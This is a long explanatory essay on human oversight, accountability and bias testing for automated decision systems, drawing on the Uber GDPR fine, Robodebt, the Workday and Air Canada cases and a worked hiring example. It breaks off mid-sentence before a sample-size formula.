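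The case began in France, where 171 drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Ligue complained to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch Data Protection Authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber twice after the same complaint, €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data to the United States.

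The Dutch authority's decision on the deactivations is dated 17 August 2026, and the authority announced it four days later. It applied both parts of the Article 22 test. The decisions were solely automated because no human took part in them, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). They affected drivers significantly because a blocked driver lost the income from the platform. The authority applied this reasoning to temporary suspensions as well as permanent removals. It also found that Uber had not adequately told drivers that software was making these decisions, which made it harder for them to contest the outcome.

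The fine was €824,990,000. PPC Land puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half of the 4% maximum. It is the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023.

Uber rejects the decision and has appealed. It told Reuters that its fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated a suspected fraudster without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation for any reason. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that low ratings led to 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out fraud suspensions, so it doesn't show how many drivers lost income to them. Uber also says, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), that it ended the practices years ago and that its current policies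 include human review and a way to dispute a suspension.

The two sides disagree about a fact and about how to apply the law. Internal records ought to show whether software alone made permanent removals. But even if Uber is right about that, the temporary suspensions remain in dispute, and Uber defends them as short. The appeal may therefore depend on how long someone must go without income before the effect counts as significant. A few days could be enough for a driver with rent or a car payment due. A dispute process does not answer the charge either, unless one of the exceptions applied, because Article 22 otherwise requires a human to take part before the decision is made.

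### The case for requiring a person

The most practical reasons to require human involvement are the severity of a possible mistake and the difficulty of reversing it. An appeal can restore a driver's account but can't undo a rent payment missed while the account was suspended. If a patient deteriorates while an insurer reconsiders a refusal, a later approval may come too late. When harm would occur before a correction, only a check before the decision takes effect protects the person. The case for requiring a human is much weaker when a correction would come in time, and a deployer can sometimes make that possible by delaying the harm. For example, a platform that keeps paying a driver while it investigates a low rating has less need for a human check when the software first flags the driver.

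Some decisions also require discretion. Green, who is mostly critical of oversight mandates, explains that officials such as judges and social workers have to treat everyone consistently and also respond to individual circumstances, and that these aims conflict. Software that follows fixed criteria can apply them consistently, but it cannot decide that a parent's missed appointments matter less because a child was in hospital, unless someone anticipated that case. If the aims of a decision are ambiguous or in conflict, a person has to weigh them in each case.

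A person may also be needed for a related reason, which is that a case may be unlike any in the model's training data. The hiring system that Gaube and colleagues describe learned from 1,000 earlier applicants. If none of them had trained abroad or spent ten years in the army, the score for an applicant who had is an extrapolation, though it looks the same on the screen as any other score. A person reading the file may see at once that it is unusual. This is a good reason to send unusual files to a person, but a weaker reason to have a person read every file, since someone who has read several hundred ordinary files may miss an unusual one too.

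The argument from dignity is the hardest of these to assess. Many people feel that being judged by a machine treats them as less than a person, and Green cites research in which people described evaluation by algorithms as dehumanising. The complaint may be that nobody considered them. If so, a human who only clicks "approve" does not resolve it, and neither does a recruiter who skims a CV for a few seconds. Dignity may require somebody to give the case real attention, which a law can demand only indirectly. The argument is also weaker where the person would rather have a fast answer, as with a small loan or an approved claim.

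### Two cases against mandates

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches fail because people cannot reliably do what the policies require. In most of the research he reviews, people followed bad advice from algorithms and overrode good advice.

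His explanation is that oversight gives people a harder task than they had before, because judging whether a prediction is right can be more difficult than making one. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes.

Green's other objection is that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that nobody should use, and shifts blame from the leaders who chose it to the staff who operate it. This would be true even if reviewers did well. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he acknowledged that the facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. Green also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis*, which allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence.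 The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no purpose if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, a better safeguard than the judge's discretion is needed.

His alternative is institutional approval in two stages. First, the agency must justify in writing why an algorithm should be used in the decision, and must show by experiment that the planned human oversight works. It would test the oversight on members of the public, then on the professionals who will use the algorithm, and would keep monitoring it after launch. Second, the public or an elected body must approve the plan. His model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

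For the first stage, Green compares how much discretion a decision needs with how trustworthy the algorithm is, meaning how strongly rigorous, open testing supports it. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the agency can rely mainly on software. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs much discretion, people should decide alone. In all other cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only to the extent that research shows it helps.

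There are good replies to parts of this. The research is mixed, and Green himself cites a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His argument about the harder task is strongest when the reviewer sees only what the algorithm saw. A recruiter who listens to the original recording instead of reading a garbled transcript has information that the tool lacks, and can catch its mistake without being better at prediction.

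Mandates also have a practical advantage that Green underrates. The Dutch authority only had to show that no human took part and that drivers lost income. Proving that Uber's software was inaccurate or biased would have required a long technical dispute over data that Uber holds. A rule that a regulator can enforce with such simple facts is worth keeping, even if complying with it does not guarantee good decisions. The value of institutional approval depends on the institution. A council that is eager to save money may approve a poor tool after a public meeting, and a private employer does not answer to a council.

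These replies do not refute Green's point about false security. If a deployer would not run a tool without human review, it needs evidence that the review works before it runs the tool. Canada comes closer to this than most governments, because it requires departments to publish an impact assessment before launch and to get senior approval at the higher impact levels. But those approvals come from inside the government, and neither the 2023 Directive nor the 2024 draft requires a test of whether officials can catch the system's errors.

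By contrast, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that none of the main justifications for such a right supports it in general. He argues that machines are sometimes more accurate, that human decision-makers often give people neither reasons nor a chance to take part, and that humans also judge individuals by generalisations. Huq would limit machine decisions to tasks that prediction tools can technically perform. For those tasks, he proposes an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would address due process, privacy and discrimination as well as statistical calibration.

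Huq is right that a human decision has no special value if it is hasty or prejudiced, and his proposal would direct effort towards improving the tool, which affects everyone it scores. But it offers little to someone who is an exception. Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool gives each of 1,000 applicants a 5% chance of being qualified, and the employer rejects them all. The fifty who are qualified have no complaint about the tool's calibration, yet a person who read their files might have found some of them. Huq could answer that the same reader would probably reject qualified people among the other applicants, perhaps more than fifty. That may be so, but only a test of the reader and the tool on the same files would settle it.

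A right of the kind Huq proposes would also be hard for individuals to enforce. An Uber driver can tell that his account was deactivated overnight without anyone contacting him, but he cannot check whether a fraud score is well calibrated, because that takes data on thousands of other drivers. A regulator or an auditor would have to exercise the right on people's behalf, and it seems better as an addition to human review than as a replacement for it.

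### Choosing a level

Given the arguments on both sides, the deployer could ask a series of questions in order, stopping at the first one that settles the level of human involvement. If the law requires a stricter level, the deployer applies that instead.

1. Would the use be wrong even if the tool were accurate, or is there no good evidence that the tool works for this task? If either is true, use no AI.
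2. Does a good decision depend on weighing aims or circumstances that nobody can write down in advance? If so, a human makes every decision, and the tool at most supplies information.
3. Could a wrongful adverse outcome do serious harm before the person got it corrected? If so, a human confirms every adverse outcome before it takes effect.
4. Will people learn of the decision, know that they can ask for review, and get an answer in time for it to matter? If so, review on request is enough. If not, a human confirms every adverse outcome.

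The deployer should monitor decisions in aggregate at every level that uses AI, but should rely on that monitoring alone only where a decision is not high-impact. At every level, it should also send a case to a person when the input is damaged or unlike anything in the tool's tests. It should not count human review as a safeguard until it has tested whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

The example employer passes the first question. Scoring applicants for fitness is lawful in principle, and the tool matches the panel on 95% of files, though it misses far more qualified people in group B than in group A. On the second question, choosing whom to interview mostly means predicting who is qualified. The final choice between candidates involves more judgement, so a manager should make it.

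The answer to the third question determines whether a human must take part. A rejected applicant loses the chance to interview, and a successful review can't restore that chance once someone else has the job. A recruiter should therefore read each of the 6,480 files before the rejection is sent, which takes a little over three people working full time. One file in twenty belongs to a qualified applicant, so even a recruiter who made no mistakes would need 100 minutes of reading to find each one.

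This saves only about 290 hours a month compared with reading everything, and management will object that it removes most of the tool's benefit. If that saving is too small to justify the purchase, the business case depended on rejecting people without reading their applications. The employer could instead send rejections early and hold interview places open while applicants ask for review. That would fix the timing, and in the EU the contract exception might permit it. But if one in ten asked for review, it would reach only about 32 of the 324 qualified applicants who were wrongly rejected. The decision owner should therefore choose this option only with a written explanation of why the employer accepts the other 292 errors.

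The answer changes if the employer later uses similar software to flag staff for dismissal. Whether to dismiss someone depends on circumstances that a score leaves out, such as an illness, a bad manager or a promise somebody made. This makes the second question decisive, and a human should make every decision. California's SB 947 would require less, since it would let an employer rely primarily on the software as long as a human corroborates the result.

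## Naming who answers for the decision

Having recruiters read the 6,480 files before any rejection goes out helps applicants only if somebody hires enough recruiters, lets them overrule the tool and checks whether they ever do. An accountability record is a short document that lists, for one system, who approved its use, who owns the decisions, who tests the system, who reviews cases, who can suspend it, and whom each of them reports to. Writing one for a system already in use is a quick way to find duties that nobody holds.

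### A record for the example employer

The version below gives job titles. A real record would add a name and start date to each title, and would include the version of the tool and the threshold that the chief operating officer approved.

| Duty | Who holds it | What they can do without permission | Time set aside | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved the use | Chief operating officer | Refuse, set conditions, withdraw approval | Two days a year | Chief executive |
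| Owns the decisions | Head of recruitment | Change the threshold, assign more reviewers, suspend the tool | One day a week | Chief operating officer |
| Tests the system | Analyst in internal audit | Open any file or log, send findings to the board unedited | 60 hours a month, including 42 to read 500 sampled files | Head of internal audit, who reports to the board's audit committee |
| Reviews cases | Four recruiters | Overturn any recommendation before the letter goes out | 540 hours a month between them | Recruitment manager, who reports to the head of recruitment |
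| Can suspend the tool | Head of recruitment or compliance director, each acting alone | Stop the tool the same day | On call | Chief operating officer |
| Answers for the software | Developer's product manager | Fix or withdraw a faulty version | As the contract requires | The developer's management, with a contractual duty to warn the head of recruitment of faults |

Everyone on the list needs authority, information and time. If the employer assigned one full-time recruiter to the reviews instead of four, that recruiter would have about 167 hours a month for 6,480 files, or 93 seconds for each, and would probably approve most of them unread. Recruiters also need the original recordings to catch transcription errors, and the authority to reverse a decision themselves, because a recruiter who needs a manager's signature for every reversal will soon stop asking.

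The head of recruitment also needs to be told if the transcription module fails, to have the power to switch the tool off, and to have time to read the warning. A simple check is to ask the IT staff whether they would stop the tool this afternoon if the head of recruitment phoned them, and who would then screen tomorrow's applications.

The analyst should not report to the head of recruitment, because the analyst's findings may embarrass whoever chose the threshold. A head of recruitment who sets the analyst's pay could delay a finding that the tool misses more qualified people in group B, or ask for a softer summary. This can happen without bad faith, because people naturally check bad results more than good ones. A small firm without an audit department can hire an outside tester, but the board should sign the contract and receive the report, because a tester whom the head of recruitment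 can replace has much the same problem as an employee.

### Duties of the developer and the deployer

The EU's AI Act places most design duties on the developer, which it calls the "provider". For a high-risk system, the developer must manage risks, check the training data, write instructions, and design the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the developer must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. Afterwards, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must check that the data it feeds in suits the system's purpose, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend its use of the system if it poses a serious risk.

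A deployer can unintentionally become the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants could therefore take on all the design duties, even though it has no access to the training data.

Regulators can fine either party for breaking these rules, but the Act does not settle who compensates a rejected applicant. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI and withdrew it in 2025, which leaves the question mostly to national law.

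Under Colorado's Act, from January 2027, a court must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer when someone sues under the state's discrimination laws over a decision that an AI output materially influenced. Suppose an applicant wins $200,000 from the example employer and its developer. The developer knew that its transcription module failed on some accents and told nobody, while the employer ignored a warning from its own analyst. If the court assigned 75% of the fault to the developer, the developer would owe $150,000 and the employer $50,000. The Act does not make either party liable for the whole sum, so if the developer went bankrupt, the applicant might recover only the employer's share unless another law allowed more.

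The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Any one of these meets that condition, so a manual that describes only narrow uses does not protect a developer whose sales staff promised more. A deployer should keep the sales presentation as well as the manual.

Colorado also voids any contract term that protects a developer or deployer from paying damages for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. Software companies often ask customers to cover their legal losses, and a large company can impose that term on a small employer. The ban doesn't apply to a developer that met its documentation duties if the customer used the tool in a way the developer never intended or promoted. Either party can still buy insurance.

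Contracts are still useful for getting information. Colorado requires developers to disclose known limitations and give notice of material updates, but only "within a reasonable time". The example employer could ask for notice of faults within two working days, a test version before each update, and scores in a form its analyst can compare across groups.

### Air Canada and Workday

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, and it refused his claim.

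Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information its website chatbot gave about a discounted fare. In February 2024, the tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal remarked that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The ruling does not bind other courts, and a discounted fare is not a high-impact decision. But the reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a deployer that blamed its software for rejecting a job applicant.

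Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American company that develops and sells recruitment software, but none of the employers he had applied to. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

Workday argued that federal employment discrimination laws do not cover software vendors. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in July 2024 in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), noting that the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. A vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. But a company that makes spreadsheets is not an agent merely because an employer uses one to filter out older applicants, since the employer alone decides whom to reject.

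Lin asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening, and the employers in her example did not. Lin was concerned that nobody would be liable without agency liability. She dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

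The latest ruling on liability came on 22 June 2026 and allowed claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin treated an agent as directly liable under that law for what it does on an employer's behalf. Workday's liability therefore does not depend on first proving that a customer broke the law. The plaintiffs also argued that Workday was an employer because it had used the same tools to hire its own staff, but Lin struck out that theory because they had no permission to add it.

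All these rulings assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated or that Workday acted as an agent. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin not to certify a class that could include millions of applicants, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It argues that each customer configures the software differently and that nobody has shown its tools assessed most of the applications, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Lin plans a hearing on the class in March 2027.

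Workday also told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". That could help either side. It supports Workday's position that employers never delegated the decision. But general agency law also requires an agent to be subject to the principal's control, and Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that a right of control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit results or override them. If customers had those powers and let the tool reject people anyway, Workday's argument would fit the plaintiffs' case quite well. Records of how often recruiters departed from the recommendations would be better evidence than the contract.

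Employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to somebody else, so Workday's customers will not be protected even if Workday loses. The example employer's record should therefore name both someone at the developer and someone at the employer.

### Officials and waivers in the US government

Memorandum M-25-21 requires an official to sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use of AI in US federal agencies. Vought encourages agencies to choose someone who also answers for the result of the programme, a role close to that of a decision owner. Before the official signs, a reviewer in the agency who took no part in developing the system must examine the impact assessment, and the official must receive the reviewer's comments.

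Only the agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, and the officer cannot delegate that power. The officer must conclude in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days.

The ban on delegation makes it harder to grant a waiver at a junior level, where nobody senior has to defend it. But the chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so may be reluctant to let a safeguard delay a launch. The officer can also waive the independent review. The reviewer must not have helped develop the system, but the memo does not stop an agency from choosing someone who works for the official accepting the risk. The example employer could copy the rule against delegation but give the power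 to waive to its compliance director, who has no targets for adopting AI.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from welfare recipients based on a calculation that its lawyers had questioned before the scheme began. The software followed fixed rules, so M-25-21's definition of AI would not cover it.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The system took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. For example, someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and then claim benefits and truthfully report no income. Their annual pay of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. The system would wrongly infer A$500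 of hidden income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in total. Unless the person could disprove this, the department demanded repayment of the amount by which the supposed income would have reduced their benefits. Some demands concerned payments from as far back as 2010, for which many people no longer had payslips.

The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, authorised further work on the proposal. On 25 March 2015, a Cabinet committee approved it based on a document that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. A Royal Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew about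 both and was central to drafting that document.

By the end of 2016, the scheme had attracted heavy public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began to investigate. According to the Royal Commission, Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, did not mention the 2014 advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017. Officials later handed it over with new advice, which the Royal Commission found to be wrong and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. They also said, falsely, that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully.

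Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that a tribunal hearing individual appeals repeatedly rejected averaging, but its decisions did not stop the scheme. Each decision settled one person's debt. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government then cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid what it had collected.

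In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Albanese quoted as prime minister in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Neilson (2023) reports in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that the commission also found in-house lawyers at both departments were "compromised". In 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

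Consequences for individuals were slower and narrower. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission published findings that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Withnell by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015, and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. It referred nobody to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence, and key admissions made during its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial.

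Several bodies could demand an explanation for Robodebt. The Cabinet committee could have refused the proposal and the Ombudsman could have condemned it, but officials withheld or distorted the information both needed. The tribunal understood the problem but could fix only the case in front of it.

The example employer can reduce this risk by adding an entry for objections to its record. The entry would contain all legal advice and test reports in full, the instructions given to the lawyers and testers, and the date the chief operating officer read each document. Lawyers and testers should send their documents directly to the chief operating officer, because a summary from the team that wants approval can leave out the main problem. Dishonest officials could still falsify the record, but they would have to hide a document that its author had already sent to somebody else. The employer should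 also record the cause of every successful appeal, so that ten rulings against the same method prompt a review of it.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

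One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Early accounts blamed the operators, although the designers had given them a misleading panel.

The person nearest the system may also be partly at fault. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators also found that the software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and that Uber supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was careless, but she had no control over the software or Uber's decision to rely on one person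 to stay alert for hours.

Recruiters at the example employer could end up in the same position. Suppose one recruiter has to review all 6,480 files, and a rejected applicant sues. The employer could truthfully say that the recruiter approved the rejection and was free to overturn it. But the record would also include the 93 seconds allowed for each file and the name of the person who approved that staffing. The recruiter could then fairly be held responsible for ignoring a file they had time to read, and the head of recruitment for the workload.

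The employer can check each entry by imagining a specific failure and asking whether the person named could have known about it in time and acted on it. If not, the employer should name someone who could, or give the person already named the power they lack. It should do this before launch, because after a failure everyone has a reason to understate their own power.

### Scapegoats and excessive caution

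A critic could reply that the record only shifts misplaced blame to someone more senior. When something goes wrong, the board can dismiss the head of recruitment and change nothing else. This is a danger, especially if the board chose the tool and then named a middle manager as its owner.

The record offers some protection to the people named in it if they can write in it. Suppose the head of recruitment asks for four reviewers and the chief operating officer pays for one. If the record includes both the request and the refusal, the chief operating officer has to answer for the shortage. Named people should sign their entries and be able to add objections, and the audit committee should keep dated copies so that nobody can rewrite the entries later. A board determined to blame someone can still do so, but that person will have evidence to use in a tribunal or with a regulator.

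The standard for blame also matters. Since 2016, British banks have had to give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing in that responsibility only if it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. An employer could adopt the same standard, so that a head of recruitment who tested the tool, read the results and acted on them would not lose their job over an unforeseeable error.

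Excessive caution is harder to prevent because it can look like good management. The head of recruitment will hear more about wasted interviews than about missed applicants, so one who fears blame may raise the threshold and reject even more qualified people. Suspending the tool at the first sign of trouble would give staff about 290 more hours of applications to read each month, and recruiters make mistakes when they are tired.

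In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people tend to think more carefully when they expect to explain how they reached a decision than when they expect others to judge only the outcome. The audit committee could therefore ask the head of recruitment to explain the choice of threshold using both kinds of error, and to compare the tool with recruiters working without it. Having to justify missed applicants as well as wasted interviews would give the head less reason to reject people to be safe.

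## Preparing a test for bias: outcomes, groups and data

Before testing the example employer's screening tool, the analyst in internal audit must choose which outcome to examine, what to treat as the truth, which groups to compare and where to get data about those groups. These choices can make the same tool look fair or unfair. The analyst should write them down before seeing any results, so that nobody can later pick the version of the test that looks best.

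### Which outcome to test

The analyst could test the tool's scores, its recommendations, the decisions recruiters make after reading the files, or the later effect on who gets a job.

A fair score can still lead to unfair decisions. Suppose the score is equally accurate for both groups, but the employer requires 60 points for office jobs and 80 for warehouse jobs. If most of group B applies for warehouse jobs, most of its members need the higher score, and a test of the scores alone would not reveal this. Recruiters can also create a gap when they review the tool's decisions. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 100 qualified people in each of two equally large groups, and recruiters reverse 60 of those rejections in one group and 20 in the other. The final decisions then exclude 40 qualified people from the first group and 80 from the second.

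An analyst who can test only one outcome should choose the decision after human review, because that is the decision the applicant receives. Later effects are also worth checking where the employer can see them. For example, an equal share of interviews does little for applicants who use wheelchairs if the interview room can be reached only by stairs.

An employer can't tell from final decisions alone where a gap between groups comes from, and fixing a bad threshold is different from correcting a recruiter's bias. The software should therefore save the score, the threshold in force, the recommendation and the recruiter's decision as separate entries. A developer usually has only the scores, so the employer can't use the developer's test report to judge whether the decisions are fair.

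### What counts as the truth

An analyst can calculate selection rates without knowing who was qualified, but error rates require a label, the recorded answer that a tool learns to predict or that a tester compares with the tool's output. Label bias arises when the label differs from the outcome that matters, and differs more for one group than for another.

The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint it for data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. US health systems used a commercial tool to choose patients for programmes that offered extra nursing and more doctors' appointments. At the hospital in the study, the tool automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

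The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The tool did not use race as an input. The gap arose because the developer had trained the tool to predict the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to treatment.

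The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a tester who only compared its predictions with actual costs would have found almost no bias. Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated a tool without the gap in health, by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they trained new tools on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the tool predicted total cost, and 26.7% if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

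Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each score band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

These figures describe patients from 2013 to 2015. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

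Testers can now also look for the problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compared possible labels using only 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. In the US, a Biden-era federal rule prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care, but *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* describes litigation and administrative changes that make the rule's future uncertain.

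The example employer uses a panel's verdict as its label, but the panel could overlook the same qualified people as the tool. If the panel overlooked one in ten of the qualified people in group B, or 141 people, and the tool rejected all of them too, the test would show that the tool missed 204 of 1,268 qualified people in that group, or 16%. The true figure would be 345 of 1,409, or 24%.

The employer cannot detect this error by analysing only the panel's own verdicts. It can reduce the risk by removing names from the files the panel reads and having a second panel judge some of the files independently. It can also repeat the test with another label, such as whether the people it hired were still doing well a year later. If the gap between groups changes a lot with the label, the report should include both results.

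### The outcomes nobody sees

An employer that uses job performance as a label can observe it only in the people it hires, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of a university, which finds out whether a student gets good grades only if it admits them.

In the example employer's figures, the tool turned down 5% of the qualified people in group A and 16% of those in group B. An analyst who followed only the people the tool advanced would miss this difference, because the employer would never have met the people it turned down. Among those it advanced, 95% in each group would be qualified, so the tool would seem to treat both groups equally.

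Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with estimates, a practice called reject inference. For example, a lender might use the repayment records of accepted applicants to predict whether a similar applicant who was rejected would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also uses predicted outcomes to measure gaps between groups. These estimates can be wrong because rejected applicants may differ from accepted ones in ways the records leave out. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that testing a model on a different population from the one it will judge can be highly misleading, particularly for measures of fairness.

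Another remedy is to reweight the people whose outcomes are known. If applicants with a certain profile had a one in four chance of advancing, each one who did advance counts as four. This works only if the recorded information explains who advanced and everyone had some chance of advancing. A strict threshold breaks the second condition, because nobody below it advances.

Differences between human decision-makers can also help. If a lenient recruiter advances people a strict one would reject, their interviews provide evidence about the strict recruiter's rejections. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people every expert rejects never appear in the data.

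An analyst who makes no assumptions about the people the tool turned down can still calculate the best and worst cases. The tool might have missed from 0% to 61% of the qualified people in group A, and from 0% to 73% in group B. Assuming that at most one in ten of the rejected applicants was qualified narrows the ranges to 0–14% and 0–21%, but they still overlap, so they don't show which group fares worse.

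Bounds can sometimes settle the narrower question of whether a better tool could replace an existing one. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, compare an existing tool with possible replacements, using selection rates to measure fairness. In some cases, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. That would matter in a US employment case, because a practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

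The best remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes. The employer could interview a random 1% of the people the tool turned down. That would take 65 interviews a month and find about three qualified applicants. Reading files takes much less work, and the analyst already reads 500 a month. If these are a random sample of the tool's rejections, about 25 will belong to qualified people. But a file can only show whether someone seems qualified. To learn how well rejected applicants would do the job, the employer has to hire a few of them. A lender faces a harder choice, because random loans could harm people who can't repay them.

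### Which groups, and how many people

Discrimination law provides a starting list of traits to test, such as sex, ethnicity, age and disability. The analyst should also test combinations of traits, because a tool's average results for women and for older people can look almost normal even when it treats older women badly.

| Selection rate | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 36% | 44% | 40% |
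| Women | 44% | 28% | 36% |
| Both sexes | 40% | 36% | 38% |

The rates at which men and women advance differ by four percentage points, as do the rates for younger and older applicants. But only 28% of older women advance, sixteen points below the rate for both older men and younger women. Such patterns also appear in real tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which language models gave the least favourable advice about people with names associated with Black women, across 42 prompts.

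Testing more combinations of characteristics leaves fewer people in each. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, three age bands and disability status (disabled or not) make 60 combinations, so the employer's 10,000 monthly applicants would average about 167 per combination.

How many people a test needs depends on the size of the gap it should detect. Suppose the true selection rates are 40% and 32%. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which is called 80% power. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

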